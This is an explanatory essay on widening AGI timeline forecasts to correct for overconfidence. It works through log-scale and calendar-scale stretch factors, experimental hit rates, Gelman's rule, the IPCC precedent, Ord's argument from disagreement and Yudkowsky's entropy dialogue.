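# Widening AI forecasts to correct for overconfidence: the case for, the case against and the alternatives

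## What it means to widen a forecast

Widening a forecast means spreading its probability over a larger range of outcomes. The forecasts in dispute here are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do almost all the mental work people do. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so careful forecasters assign probabilities to a range of dates. Widening such a forecast puts more probability on very near and very distant dates, and less on those in between.

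People tend to make their ranges too narrow when they estimate unknown quantities, and AI forecasters seem no better. *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (2025) reports that when the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% ranges on how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half could turn out right. Some people therefore propose widening the date ranges that forecasters give for AGI, and moving very high or very low probabilities of an AI catastrophe towards the middle. Opponents reply that widening a forecast without a specific reason discards information, makes forecasters who disagree look alike, and leaves a government or a funder with nothing to act on. Others would leave the middle of a forecast alone and change only how it treats distant dates.

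### A date as a distribution

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level of ability. The median is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that AI has reached that level. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which that chance is 10% and 90%. The 80% interval runs between those two dates, which leaves a 20% chance that the true date lies outside it.

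Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his timelines in this form. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses one of his forecasts, for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The most likely year is 2028, the median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The most likely year comes before the median because the curve has a long tail to the right. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028.

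Forecasters have to state the level of AI ability along with the dates. For superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly everything, Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2195, according to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines*. If this interval and his interval for expert-level AI were both labelled "AGI", a reader might think he had become far less certain, when the two intervals are for different levels of ability.

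A forecast can also be broad without anyone widening it. Ord's own timeline is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. In the essay for Forethought, he argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident that one camp is right. He gets his broad range from that disagreement, not from multiplying a narrower range. He still argued for broad timelines in an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

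Statisticians judge a forecast like this on calibration and sharpness. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. Across many 80% intervals, for example, 80% should contain the true value. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, whether or not it is right. Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, takes both definitions from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, who call calibration a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness a property of forecasts only. We can therefore measure the sharpness of an AGI timeline on the day it is published, but not its calibration, because AGI arrives at most once and we can't calculate a frequency from one outcome. Evidence about calibration has to come from other forecasts by the same people or by people like them.

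Forecasters usually aim to be as sharp as calibration allows. A forecast with all its probability on a single point is perfectly sharp but probably badly calibrated, as Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025) note in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*. At the other extreme, an interval from tomorrow to the end of time will contain the arrival of AGI if it arrives at all, but is useless to a planner. Widening a forecast gives up sharpness in the hope of better calibration.

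Widening a forecast can help only if the forecast was too narrow. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three faults that psychologists call "overconfidence". A student who thinks she got five quiz answers right when she got three has overestimated her score. A student who thinks she beat her classmates when half of them beat her has overplaced herself. The third fault, overprecision, is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, and Moore and Healy define it as a belief distribution narrower than reality suggests it should be. In the typical experiment, people give a 90% interval for something like the length of the Nile, and the interval contains the right answer less than half the time. Widening is meant to correct overprecision. If a forecaster's dates are all ten years too early, the direct correction is to move the median later.

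### The stretch factor

Two imaginary forecasters define AGI the same way, for example as the expert-level AI in Kokotajlo's forecast. Forecaster A's median is 4 years from the day of the forecast, with an 80% interval of 2 to 8 years. Forecaster B's median is 16 years, with an 80% interval of 8 to 32 years.

Both use a lognormal curve, which means that the logarithm of the time until AGI follows a normal curve, the symmetrical bell. Equal ratios become equal distances on a logarithmic scale, so A thinks AGI is exactly as likely to take less than half the median time as to take more than double it. A lognormal curve gives no probability to negative times. It rises to an early peak and then trails off slowly to the right, which is roughly the shape of most published timelines.

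The stretch factor is the number that multiplies the spread of a forecast while the median stays where it is. On a log scale, the distance of a percentile from the median is a ratio, and multiplying a logarithm means raising the ratio to a power. With *m* for the median, *q* for any percentile and *k* for the stretch factor:

new *q* = *m* × (*q* / *m*)^*k*

Suppose *k* is 2. A's upper end, 8, is 2 times the median. Squaring that ratio gives 4, so the new upper end is 4 times the median, or 16. A's lower end, 2, is half the median, and squaring one half gives a quarter, so the new lower end is 1. A's interval widens from 2–8 to 1–16, and the same steps widen B's from 8–32 to 4–64.

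The chance of AGI within 5 years depends on the median and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time to AGI. The 90th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median. For both forecasters that distance is ln 2, or 0.693, so the standard deviation is about 0.54, and a stretch factor of 2 doubles it to about 1.08. A's median is 4 years, so the five-year mark lies ln(5/4) = 0.223 above it on the log scale. That is 0.41 standard deviations before the stretch and 0.21 after, so A's chance of AGI within 5 years falls from 66% to 58%. B's median is 16 years, which puts the five-year mark at ln(5/16) = −1.163 relative to the median. That is 2.15 standard deviations below the median before the stretch and 1.08 below it after, so B's chance rises from 1.6% to 14%.

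The same widening therefore reduces A's five-year probability by about an eighth and multiplies B's by about nine. It also raises A's chance of AGI within one year from about 0.5% to 10%, which may surprise people who think of widening as a way to restrain bold claims. A's most likely arrival time moves earlier, from about year 3 to a little after year 1, while the average wait grows from 4.6 years to 7.2. Only the median stays the same, because the definition of widening keeps it fixed.

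The alternative is to stretch in plain calendar years. Distance from the median is then a difference, and the rule becomes:

new *q* = *m* + *k* × (*q* − *m*)

With a stretch factor of 2, A's upper end moves from 4 years above the median to 8 above, at year 12. Its lower end moves from 2 years below the median to 4 below, at year 0, the day of the forecast. Ten percent of A's probability now falls on dates that have already passed without AGI. With a stretch factor of 3, the lower end is two years in the past, and nearly a quarter of the probability falls on past dates. A forecaster can remove that probability and scale up the rest, but after a stretch of 2 this shifts A's median from 4 years to about 4.6, and the median was supposed to stay fixed.

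| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Median, in years | 4 | 16 |
| 80% interval as stated | 2 to 8 | 8 to 32 |
| Stretched by 2, log scale | 1 to 16 | 4 to 64 |
| Stretched by 2, calendar scale | 0 to 12 | 0 to 48 |
| Chance within 5 years, as stated | 66% | 1.6% |
| Same, after the log stretch | 58% | 14% |
| Same, after the calendar stretch | 59%, of which 10 points in the past | 22%, of which 10 points in the past |

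Adding and subtracting the same amount works for forecasts of growth and inflation, because both can be negative. Becker and colleagues build their intervals this way, starting from an International Monetary Fund point forecast and using the Fund's past errors to set the distance on each side. A waiting time can't be negative, so the same method can give it an impossible lower bound.

Widening a forecast on the log scale keeps the early end of the interval from falling before the forecast date, but it can push the late end very far out. Measured from March 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was about 1 year away, his median 4 years and his 90th percentile roughly 25 years. Doubling the spread on the calendar scale would give an interval from two years before the forecast to 46 years after it, while doubling it on the log scale would give one from three months to 156 years after it. A proposal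 to make a forecast twice as wide therefore needs to specify the scale.

### Whose forecast, and whose belief

People use "widening" for three different acts, and an argument for one of them need not support the others.

A forecaster may correct their own forecast, as two members of the forecasting group behind *AI 2027* did publicly in December 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Each ran a computer model of AI progress with their own settings and then adjusted the output by judgement. Kokotajlo's adjustment was close to a pure stretch. He kept the median and raised the probability in both tails, to about 9% that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and about 6% that there would be no AGI even in 2050.

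His colleague Eli Lifland both shifted and widened his forecast. He moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because the model might have unknown flaws and left out possible shortages of data. If he had only lengthened every waiting time in the same proportion as the median, his 90th percentile would have been about 2074, so roughly half of the 23-year change is a shift and half is widening. Corrections made for a reason often do both, since a reason to doubt a model usually makes errors in one direction more likely than in the other. New evidence also moves the median. About three months later, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

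An analyst may instead correct somebody else's forecast. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a statistical model for correcting an expert's overconfidence, starting from the common case in which the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Because the analyst cannot see how the expert arrived at the numbers, the analyst may widen a forecast that the expert has already widened. Stretch factors on the log scale multiply, so if A had already doubled the spread of a private estimate before publishing a range of 2 to 8 years, a reader who doubles it again has stretched the original by a factor of 4. If A then reads that the public discounts such forecasts and responds by doubling the published range to 1 to 16 years, readers who still double it end up with a range of 3 months to 64 years.

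Finally, a forecaster may report a wider range than they believe. A commenter on the blog post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* points out that rewarding only accuracy gives people a reason to do this, since a wide enough interval is certain to contain the true value. Reporting the wider range doesn't change the forecaster's own belief, but it misleads everyone else about how much the forecaster knows.

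Stated ranges can also be narrower than the beliefs behind them. In their post, Mandelkern and his co-author suggest that people asked for a range try to give one that is informative as well as accurate. One commenter under *Broad Timelines* deliberately states a slightly narrower timeline than the one they hold after taking other experts into account, so that people do not copy views that were themselves copied. A reader who slightly widened that commenter's range would be recovering the commenter's belief, not correcting a bias. The published range alone does not show which of these cases applies.

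Stating a forecast as a single number can also make it sound narrower than it is. Ord observes in his essay for Forethought that almost everyone who hears "4 years" will understand something like "between 3 and 5 years", which is not what Kokotajlo means. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters cannot rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The two dates give listeners a broader picture without widening the underlying forecasts.

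### A single probability has no width

Much of the argument about AI risk concerns a single probability, such as a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Unlike a forecast of a date, this forecast has only two possible outcomes, with 10% on "yes" and 90% on "no", so it has no interval to widen.

People sometimes give a range, such as "5 to 15%". If they think every value in that range is equally likely to be the right one, their overall probability of catastrophe is the average, 10%. Widening the range to "0 to 20%" leaves the average at 10%, so the fair price of a bet on the event doesn't change.

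Widening a single probability therefore needs its own definition, which stretched timelines only partly provide. When the timelines were stretched, A's chance of AGI within 5 years fell from 66% to 58% and B's rose from 1.6% to 14%. Both moved towards 50% because a stretch holds the median fixed, and the median is the date by which the chance is 50%. Moving a probability towards a chosen point is called shrinkage. A yes-or-no question has no median date to hold fixed, so someone has to choose that point, and humility alone doesn't imply that it should be 50% for an AI catastrophe.

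## The case for stretching stated ranges

A forecast of a date, unlike a single probability, has a width, and psychologists have studied how badly people judge such widths for more than fifty years. Their results are the strongest argument for stretching. When people state ranges for unknown quantities, the ranges are nearly always too narrow, by a large margin, and people who have heard about this error keep making it. Asking AI forecasters to be humbler will therefore probably not do much. It would be better to multiply the spread of their forecasts by a number taken from the experiments.

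### How narrow the ranges are

The best-known experiment dates from 1969 and is described in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (online edition 2013). The two Harvard researchers asked students for a 98% range for each of several unknown quantities. The students' ranges missed the truth 42% of the time instead of 2%, according to Yaniv and Foster's *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997). The 50% ranges were also too narrow, since the true value fell outside them twice as often as inside, rather than equally often.

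Later experiments found much the same. Mandelkern and his co-author put the usual hit rate for 90% ranges, meaning the share that contain the truth, at 40 to 60%. People almost never give ranges that are too wide. Knowing the subject doesn't seem to fix the problem. Yaniv and Foster cite several groups of business managers whose 90% ranges for quantities in their own fields, such as petroleum and banking, contained the truth between 38% and 58% of the time. The managers may still have known more than outsiders. If their errors were smaller but their ranges were proportionally narrower, their hit rate would be no better.

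People also seem to pay little attention to the level of confidence they are asked for. Yaniv and Foster put the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group answered as if a friend had asked casually, in whatever unit felt comfortable, such as a decade or a century. Another gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error. The third was asked for 95% ranges. Although this group had reason to give much wider ranges than the others, its typical width was 13.2, in the questions' mixed units, against 11.4 for the casual answers and 12.9 for the plus-or-minus ones, and the differences were not significant. Its ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, and none of its members was calibrated. Mandelkern and his co-author cite another experiment in which 99% ranges were statistically indistinguishable in width from 75% ranges,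 although on a normal curve they should be more than twice as wide.

Yaniv and Foster add that people do not seem to widen their ranges enough even after a warning, and that researchers have had little success with other methods of improving them. Frequent feedback does appear to work. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, point to weather forecasters, who find out almost every day whether they were right and are remarkably well calibrated. Widening ranges arithmetically is attractive partly because feedback, the best-supported remedy, isn't available to people predicting when AGI will arrive.

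### From hit rates to stretch factors

To get a stretch factor from a hit rate, assume that the errors follow a normal curve. Suppose that people's 90% ranges contain the truth half the time. Half of a normal curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the middle, and 90% of it lies within 1.645. The ranges reached 0.674 standard deviations to each side when they should have reached 1.645, so they need a stretch of 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4. In general:

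*k* = *z*(stated level) / *z*(hit rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the number of standard deviations a range must extend on each side of the middle to cover a share *p* of the area under the curve.

How people are asked for a range affects how often it contains the truth. Mandelkern and his co-author describe an experiment in which some people gave an 80% range directly, and their ranges contained the truth 39% of the time. Others gave the two ends separately, as a number with a 90% chance of being too low and a number with a 90% chance of being too high. Together these also form an 80% range, but those ranges contained the truth 57% of the time.

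| Ranges | Stated level | Hit rate | Implied stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, middle ranges | 50% | 33% | 1.6 |
| Alpert and Raiffa, wide ranges | 98% | 58% | 2.9 |
| Yaniv and Foster | 95% | 43% | 3.5 |
| Later experiments, best typical result | 90% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Later experiments, middle of the results | 90% | 50% | 2.4 |
| Later experiments, worst typical result | 90% | 40% | 3.1 |
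| Range asked for directly | 80% | 39% | 2.5 |
| Two ends asked for separately | 80% | 57% | 1.6 |

AGI forecasters mostly publish 80% intervals, so the last two rows are the closest match. On the log scale, a factor of 1.6 would widen Forecaster A's range of 2 to 8 years to about 1.3 to 12 years, and a factor of 2.5 would widen it to about 8 months to 23 years.

These factors can vary with the width of the range. Alpert and Raiffa's students needed a factor of 1.6 for their middle ranges and 2.9 for their wide ones. The two factors would match if the students' beliefs had been normal curves that were simply too narrow. For forecasts like theirs, a multiplier that corrects the middle range leaves the wide range too narrow, and one that corrects the wide range makes the middle range too wide.

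The normal curve also fits extreme errors badly. Yaniv and Foster calculated directly how much each person in the 95% group would have to widen their ranges to reach a 95% hit rate. The normal curve predicts a factor of about 3.5, but the median person needed 17, and the lowest factor in the group was 5. The questions asked for facts such as the size of a country or the date of an invention, and in 5.5% of the answers the truth lay more than ten range-widths from the midpoint. That would practically never happen if the errors were normal.

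Part of that factor of 17 may come from the choice of scale, since Yaniv and Foster widened the ranges in plain units. In their example, someone puts the US population at 200 to 260 million. Widening that range 17-fold in plain units gives minus 280 million to 740 million. Widening it 17-fold on a log scale gives about 25 million to 2.1 billion, which is at least possible.

The stretch needed also varies a lot from person to person. The middle half of the people in the 95% group had hit rates between 29% and 52%, so their ranges would need stretching by factors of 5.3 down to 2.8, assuming a normal curve. Alpert and Raiffa thought telling people to spread out their ranges wasn't good enough, because the errors varied so much between questions and between individuals.

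### Gelman's rule

In December 2025, the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a rule that avoids widening the same range twice by starting from an uncorrected one. The forecaster guesses the quantity, puts reasonable-looking bounds around it without thinking hard about percentages, and only then widens them.

Gelman supposes that the quick range will contain the true value about a third of the time, as the 50% ranges did in 1969. A third of a normal curve lies within 0.43 standard deviations of the mean and half lies within 0.67, so the quick range must be 0.67/0.43, or 1.56, times as wide to contain the true value half the time. He rounds this to 1.5 and calls the stretched range a 50% interval. He then multiplies the width of that interval by 3 to get a 95% interval. For quantities that can't be negative, he makes these calculations on the log scale.

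Gelman tried the rule on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady. His quick range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, with a centre on the log scale of about 45,000. The upper bound is 2.24 times the centre, and 2.24 to the power 1.5 is about 3.3, so the widened 50% interval runs from about 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the quick range, and Gelman conceded that he hadn't needed to widen it. A single question can't test a rule about how often intervals contain the true value.

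By the same reasoning, a quick range must be widened by a factor of 1.28/0.43, or about 3, to become an 80% interval. That would be the right multiplier for someone who had named two dates for AGI offhand, but far too large for a forecaster who had spent a week estimating the tails.

### Multiplying, then asking again

Decision analysts have long tried to get people to widen their own ranges by making them think harder. The 2016 experiment tested two of the usual methods on 110 undergraduates at the Polytechnic University of Turin, who answered questions about the environment and general knowledge. The student with the best score won 100 euros.

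Some students had to say whether they could think of a reason the truth might lie beyond their lowest or highest estimate, and to move that estimate if they could. Others considered an imaginary bet in which they would lose 100 euros if the truth lay beyond the estimate and win 1 euro if it did not. A student who refuses that bet thinks the chance of losing is more than about 1%, and so is less sure of that estimate than they claimed.

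Neither method had an overall effect. The students revised one or both ends of their ranges in only 262 of 824 answers, and the 90% ranges missed the truth about half the time. Ferretti and colleagues had discarded another 107 answers as too extreme to be credible. All of those missed, and counting them raises the miss rate to about 56%. Some of the extreme answers may have come from confusing units, though, and widening would be the wrong way to correct those.

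Ferretti (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision*, tested debiasing methods again in two experiments on general-knowledge questions, this time including automatic stretching. A multiplier enlarged the participant's initial range, and the participant then gave a fresh distribution over the new range. This worked better than the bets and the search for counterarguments, which were again not very effective.

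This is the most direct experimental support for the idea that widening ranges by arithmetic works better than urging people to widen them. But it supports a procedure in which the forecaster sees the widened range and then makes the final judgment. Someone who doubles the spread of a published AGI timeline leaves out that second step. We can't tell from the result how much of the improvement came from the multiplier and how much from thinking again with a wider range in view. The 2016 paper had already warned that people may anchor on limits supplied from outside, or treat them as information about the answer. A participant who treats them as information may end up better calibrated on general-knowledge questions without learning anything about judging uncertainty.

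### The climate precedent

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has treated a whole class of ranges as less certain than they appeared. Its Fifth Assessment Report used a set of climate models whose 5–95% range, taken at face value, would be a 90% interval. But in *Long-term Climate Change*, the report's chapter on long-range projections, Collins, Knutti and colleagues (2013) wrote that global temperatures at the end of the century would only "likely" fall within that range, which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%.

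Thompson explains in a briefing for the London School of Economics that the panel made this judgement after allowing for further uncertainties and for different levels of confidence in the models. In a middling scenario for greenhouse gases, the models put warming by 2081–2100 at between 1.1 and 2.6°C above the level of 1986–2005. If the probability that warming falls in that range is exactly 66%, a normal curve implies a stretch factor of 1.645/0.954, or about 1.7, and a true 90% interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 3.1°C. Since 66% is the bottom of the "likely" band, 1.7 is the largest stretch that the relabelling implies. The panel kept the numbers and lowered the confidence attached to them, which is equivalent to widening the range but doesn't require specifying new endpoints.

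The precedent shows that careful people sometimes discount a range without listing every error in it. Collins and colleagues applied the same label to all four scenarios they used. But they were using human judgement to correct computer models, whereas psychologists who propose stretching want to correct human judgement itself. The closest parallel in AI is how Kokotajlo and Lifland widened their computer model's output by hand.

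The climate example also gives little support to using one factor for every forecast. Thompson argues that more local quantities, and derived ones such as flood frequency, must be even more uncertain. A factor of 1.7 that suits global temperature would therefore be too small for floods in one river valley.

### Ord's argument from disagreement

In his essay for Forethought, Ord bases his case for broad AGI timelines on the lasting disagreement among well-informed people, not on any of these experiments. He argues that to hold a narrow range, you have to think the people who disagree with you are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, although between equals that happens about half the time. Many of them also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

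Forecasts of advanced AI can be far apart. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The two thresholds differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

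Ord also argues that many experts' forecasts are already broad. Kokotajlo, seen as a leader of the short-timelines camp, gives expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Each of the leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. When Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the combined forecasts had 80% intervals that ran from years to centuries.

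| Forecast, as of March 2026 | Median | 80% interval | Ratio of the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental tasks | 4 years | 1 year to roughly 25 | about 25 |
| Ord, AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | 12 years | 3 to 100 years | about 33 |

Ord's interval is about four times as wide as Kokotajlo's in calendar years, but the two are close in width on the log scale. Both put the 10th percentile at a quarter of the median. The 90th percentile is about 6 times the median for Kokotajlo and about 8 times for Ord, a stretch factor of less than 1.2 on that side. Most of the difference between the forecasts is that Ord's dates are later, partly because his threshold is more demanding.

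In his July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord still gave a median of 2038 and could not rule out AI of that kind arriving within nine months.

The breadth of Ord's forecast comes from disagreement among experts, so it should shrink when they converge. Ord describes some convergence, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner. Before ChatGPT, "long timelines" meant no sign of AGI within 30 years, but now many people in that camp expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. A multiplier from psychology would stay the same, because it is based on how people state ranges and not on how many of them agree.

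Ord's argument depends heavily on whom a forecaster counts as an equal. A forecaster who has found a definite mistake in the other camp's reasoning has less cause to give that camp much weight, and may reasonably settle on a narrower range than Ord's. Agreement can also mislead, because experts who read one another's work can converge without any new evidence. Still, Ord's argument has an advantage over the laboratory one here because it starts from people who have thought about when AGI will arrive.

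### Do the factors carry over to AGI?

Most of the factors come from people answering trivia questions with no stake in the result, but some evidence suggests that overconfidence extends beyond trivia. The managers did no better in their own fields, and the Turin students did no better on environmental questions than on general knowledge. The people Carlini surveyed, whose ranges concerned AI itself, also did badly. Forecasts also involve a kind of uncertainty that trivia questions don't, since much of what decides the date of AGI hasn't happened yet, and that might make the right factor larger.

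A method that reduces overconfidence on one kind of question can fail on another, even when people are overconfident on both. In a Carnegie Mellon dissertation, Haran divided the full range of possible values into intervals and had people assign each a probability, totaling 100%. This reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. The result looks encouraging for AGI timelines, which forecasters often give as whole distributions. But Hu and Simmons (2023) then ran ten studies in which people predicted sports games or other participants' preferences, and found that providing a whole distribution usually made people more overconfident. They had expected the opposite, and they attribute the result to the exercise reinforcing what people already believe. If that is right, an AGI forecaster who spends days refining a distribution may become more confident in it for bad reasons.

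Mandelkern and his co-author report an experiment that gives a better reason to doubt the large factors. People gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were correct, and their average answer was six. They didn't believe their own ranges deserved 90%, so a good part of their apparent overconfidence came from not giving the ranges the experimenter had asked for. On a normal curve, turning a 60% range into a 90% range means widening it by a factor of 1.645/0.842, or about 2.0. Correcting the usual hit rates of 40 to 60% takes a total factor of 2.0 to 3.1. Dividing by 2.0 leaves a factor of 1.0 to 1.6 to correct for error in the beliefs themselves.

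This calculation is rough because it combines results from different experiments, but it separates a mistake that AGI forecasters may well make from one that many of them probably don't. Someone who publishes a full curve and reads off its 10th and 90th percentiles presumably intends an 80% range. If that range needs a multiplier at all, it is more likely to be 1.3 than 3.

Even a modest multiplier greatly changes a forecast that is already wide. A multiplier of 1.6 would turn Ord's range of 3 to 100 years into roughly 16 months to 360 years, and raise his chance of transformative AI within five years from about one in five to about three in ten. His range already allows for other experts being right, so it probably includes much of the uncertainty the multiplier is supposed to add.

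Short public statements are more like the ranges people gave in the laboratory. Amodei gave no percentiles in early 2025, but suppose we read him as putting the median at the end of 2027 and the top of a 90% range at the end of 2030, with a 95% chance of arrival by then. Stretching that range by a factor of 2.4 on the log scale moves its upper end to about 2041 and lowers the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 from 95% to 75%.

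## The case against widening without a specific reason

Every forecast might be wrong, so the warning "you might be wrong" doesn't help a forecaster decide which dates deserve more probability. Critics of blanket widening therefore object to widening a forecast without naming the mistake that the extra width should cover, though they don't object to wide forecasts in themselves.

The best-known version of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It is an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, argues with people who predicted when AGI would arrive by comparing computers with brains or with evolution. One of them is the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose 2020 report estimated when AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report gave this a 10% chance of happening by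 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the 2022 blog post *Biological Anchors*. An invented character called Humbali keeps interrupting to ask Yudkowsky what happens if he is wrong.

### Humbali's argument

A forecaster in the dialogue has estimated that evolution used about 10^43 computing operations to produce the human brain, and he treats this as the amount needed to build AGI. Humbali first argues that an unknown error is as likely to lie in one direction as in the other, so we should widen the range around 10^43 and leave the median where it is, as a stretch factor does.

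Yudkowsky replies that the estimate was never equally likely to be too high or too low. Evolution takes a huge amount of computation to design a mind, and researchers look for methods that take less, so anyone could have predicted that 10^43 was too high. He also points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would expect AGI to arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts, and putting a wide range around that number wouldn't improve the forecast.

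Yudkowsky has the same complaint about the Open Philanthropy report, which combined several estimates of the computation needed. According to *Biological Anchors*, the estimates ranged from 10^24 to 10^41 operations, yet four of the report's six methods gave dates within 20 years of 2050. He thinks every method relied on the same bad comparison with biology. If so, wide ranges around each estimate could not correct the forecast's error, and he suspects the ranges made readers trust the forecast more.

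Humbali's main argument is about entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a forecast gives year *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy in bits is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A probability distribution spread evenly over 64 years has 6 bits of entropy, and one spread evenly over 128 years has 7. Humbali notices that Yudkowsky seems to expect AGI well before 2050, which puts his probability into fewer years than Open Philanthropy's and so gives it lower entropy. Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy, and so his median should move later.

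Yudkowsky answers that this argument proves too much. Suppose someone reasons that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably take about as long again. Their forecast, with a median 50,000 years away, has far more entropy than Open Philanthropy's, so it is far humbler by Humbali's measure. But it also implies about 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next 1,000 years, whether we assume a constant yearly chance or an even spread over 100,000 years. Humbali admits that he would call that overconfident.

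The example works because a forecast makes many claims at once. Moving probability away from the next 30 years makes a forecaster less confident that AGI is near and more confident that it isn't. Humbali tries to avoid this problem by declaring that a median of about 30 years, with the probability spread over the next century, is as uncertain as anyone could be. A later median would imply that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one would imply that it probably will. But his argument then no longer relies on entropy, and he is treating his own forecast as the neutral one.

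Higher entropy doesn't require a later median. One commenter under the dialogue suggests moving probability from the peak of Open Philanthropy's forecast, around 2050, to earlier years. Suppose a forecast gives the next five decades probabilities of 5%, 15%, 40%, 25% and 15%. Its entropy across the five decades is 2.07 bits and its median is 27.5 years away. Moving 20 percentage points from the third decade to the first raises the entropy to 2.29 bits and brings the median forward to 25 years.

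### Entropy needs a scale

The researcher David Dalrymple found a mathematical flaw in Humbali's argument. Entropy has no value until someone chooses a base measure, a rule for how much weight each stretch of time gets. Humbali implicitly gives every calendar year equal weight. Maximizing entropy then means staying as close as possible to that choice, and Dalrymple thinks "minimum updating" would be a better name for the method.

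A forecast's entropy depends on whether time is measured on a calendar scale or a log scale. Forecaster A's 80% interval is 2 to 8 years, and forecaster B's is 8 to 32. The two forecasts have the same width and entropy on the log scale, but B's has 2 bits more entropy on the calendar scale because each of B's dates is four times as far away. Doubling the spread of A's forecast would add only 1 bit of calendar entropy. A would therefore score as more humble on Humbali's measure by quadrupling the time to every date than by doubling the spread.

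Entropy also has no maximum when every calendar year counts equally. The future has no known end, so a forecaster can always raise the entropy by spreading the probability over a longer period. Setting a limit, such as the next 10,000 years, creates a maximum, but the forecast then depends mostly on the limit. An even spread over 10,000 years gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving in the next 100 years.

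Dalrymple points out that years aren't like the cards in a well-shuffled pack. Equal probabilities make sense for the cards because swapping the names of two cards changes nothing we know about the pack, but if we reversed the order of the years, our evidence about AGI would no longer fit. Even people who want to treat all times alike can choose between treating equal differences alike and treating equal ratios alike. If AGI will arrive between 1 and 100 years from now, giving each year the same probability implies a 9% chance that it arrives within 10 years. Treating equal ratios alike makes arrival in 1 to 10 years as likely as arrival in 10 to 100, so the chance is 50%.

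### Three ways to be wrong

A forecaster who finds "you might be wrong" too vague can ask what kind of mistake they might have made. A comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* distinguishes between mistaken observations, mistaken calculations and missing hypotheses.

A forecaster who learns that an observation was mistaken should undo whatever change of mind it caused. Suppose they predicted an earlier date for AGI because an AI system did well on a test, and then learned that the system had seen the answers during training. They should move the date later again, whether or not this widens the forecast. Often it will, because evidence usually narrows a forecast, but it can also make the forecast narrower. The commenter imagines someone who thinks they have seen an exception to gravity and becomes unsure whether dropped objects will fall. When they discover the mistake, they are again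 very confident that a dropped phone will fall.

A forecaster makes a mistaken calculation when they misjudge how likely a hypothesis was to begin with, or how strongly the evidence supports it. The right correction depends on which hypothesis they misjudged and in which direction. Someone who always makes too much of impressive demonstrations should give them less weight. Making all the hypotheses closer to equally likely would be a strange remedy, because it would also discard what the forecaster had learned from good evidence.

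Missing hypotheses are the most common problem, according to the comment, because nobody can think of every way the future might go. This error usually calls for a wider range, but the range should widen to include the kinds of surprise that tend to happen. A forecaster can often predict something about those surprises even if they can't describe them.

The dialogue's version of Moravec, a roboticist, for example, estimates in 1988 that the human brain performs 10 trillion operations per second. He expects AI of similar ability in about 2010, when supercomputers should reach that speed. He then allows for a thousandfold error in either direction, which widens the date to a range of 2000 to 2020. He has converted a specific doubt into years, but the range covers only errors in his estimate of computing power. He leaves out how much researchers would need to know about building a mind, and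 he has no way to foresee that AI systems would need an enormous separate training phase before anyone could use them.

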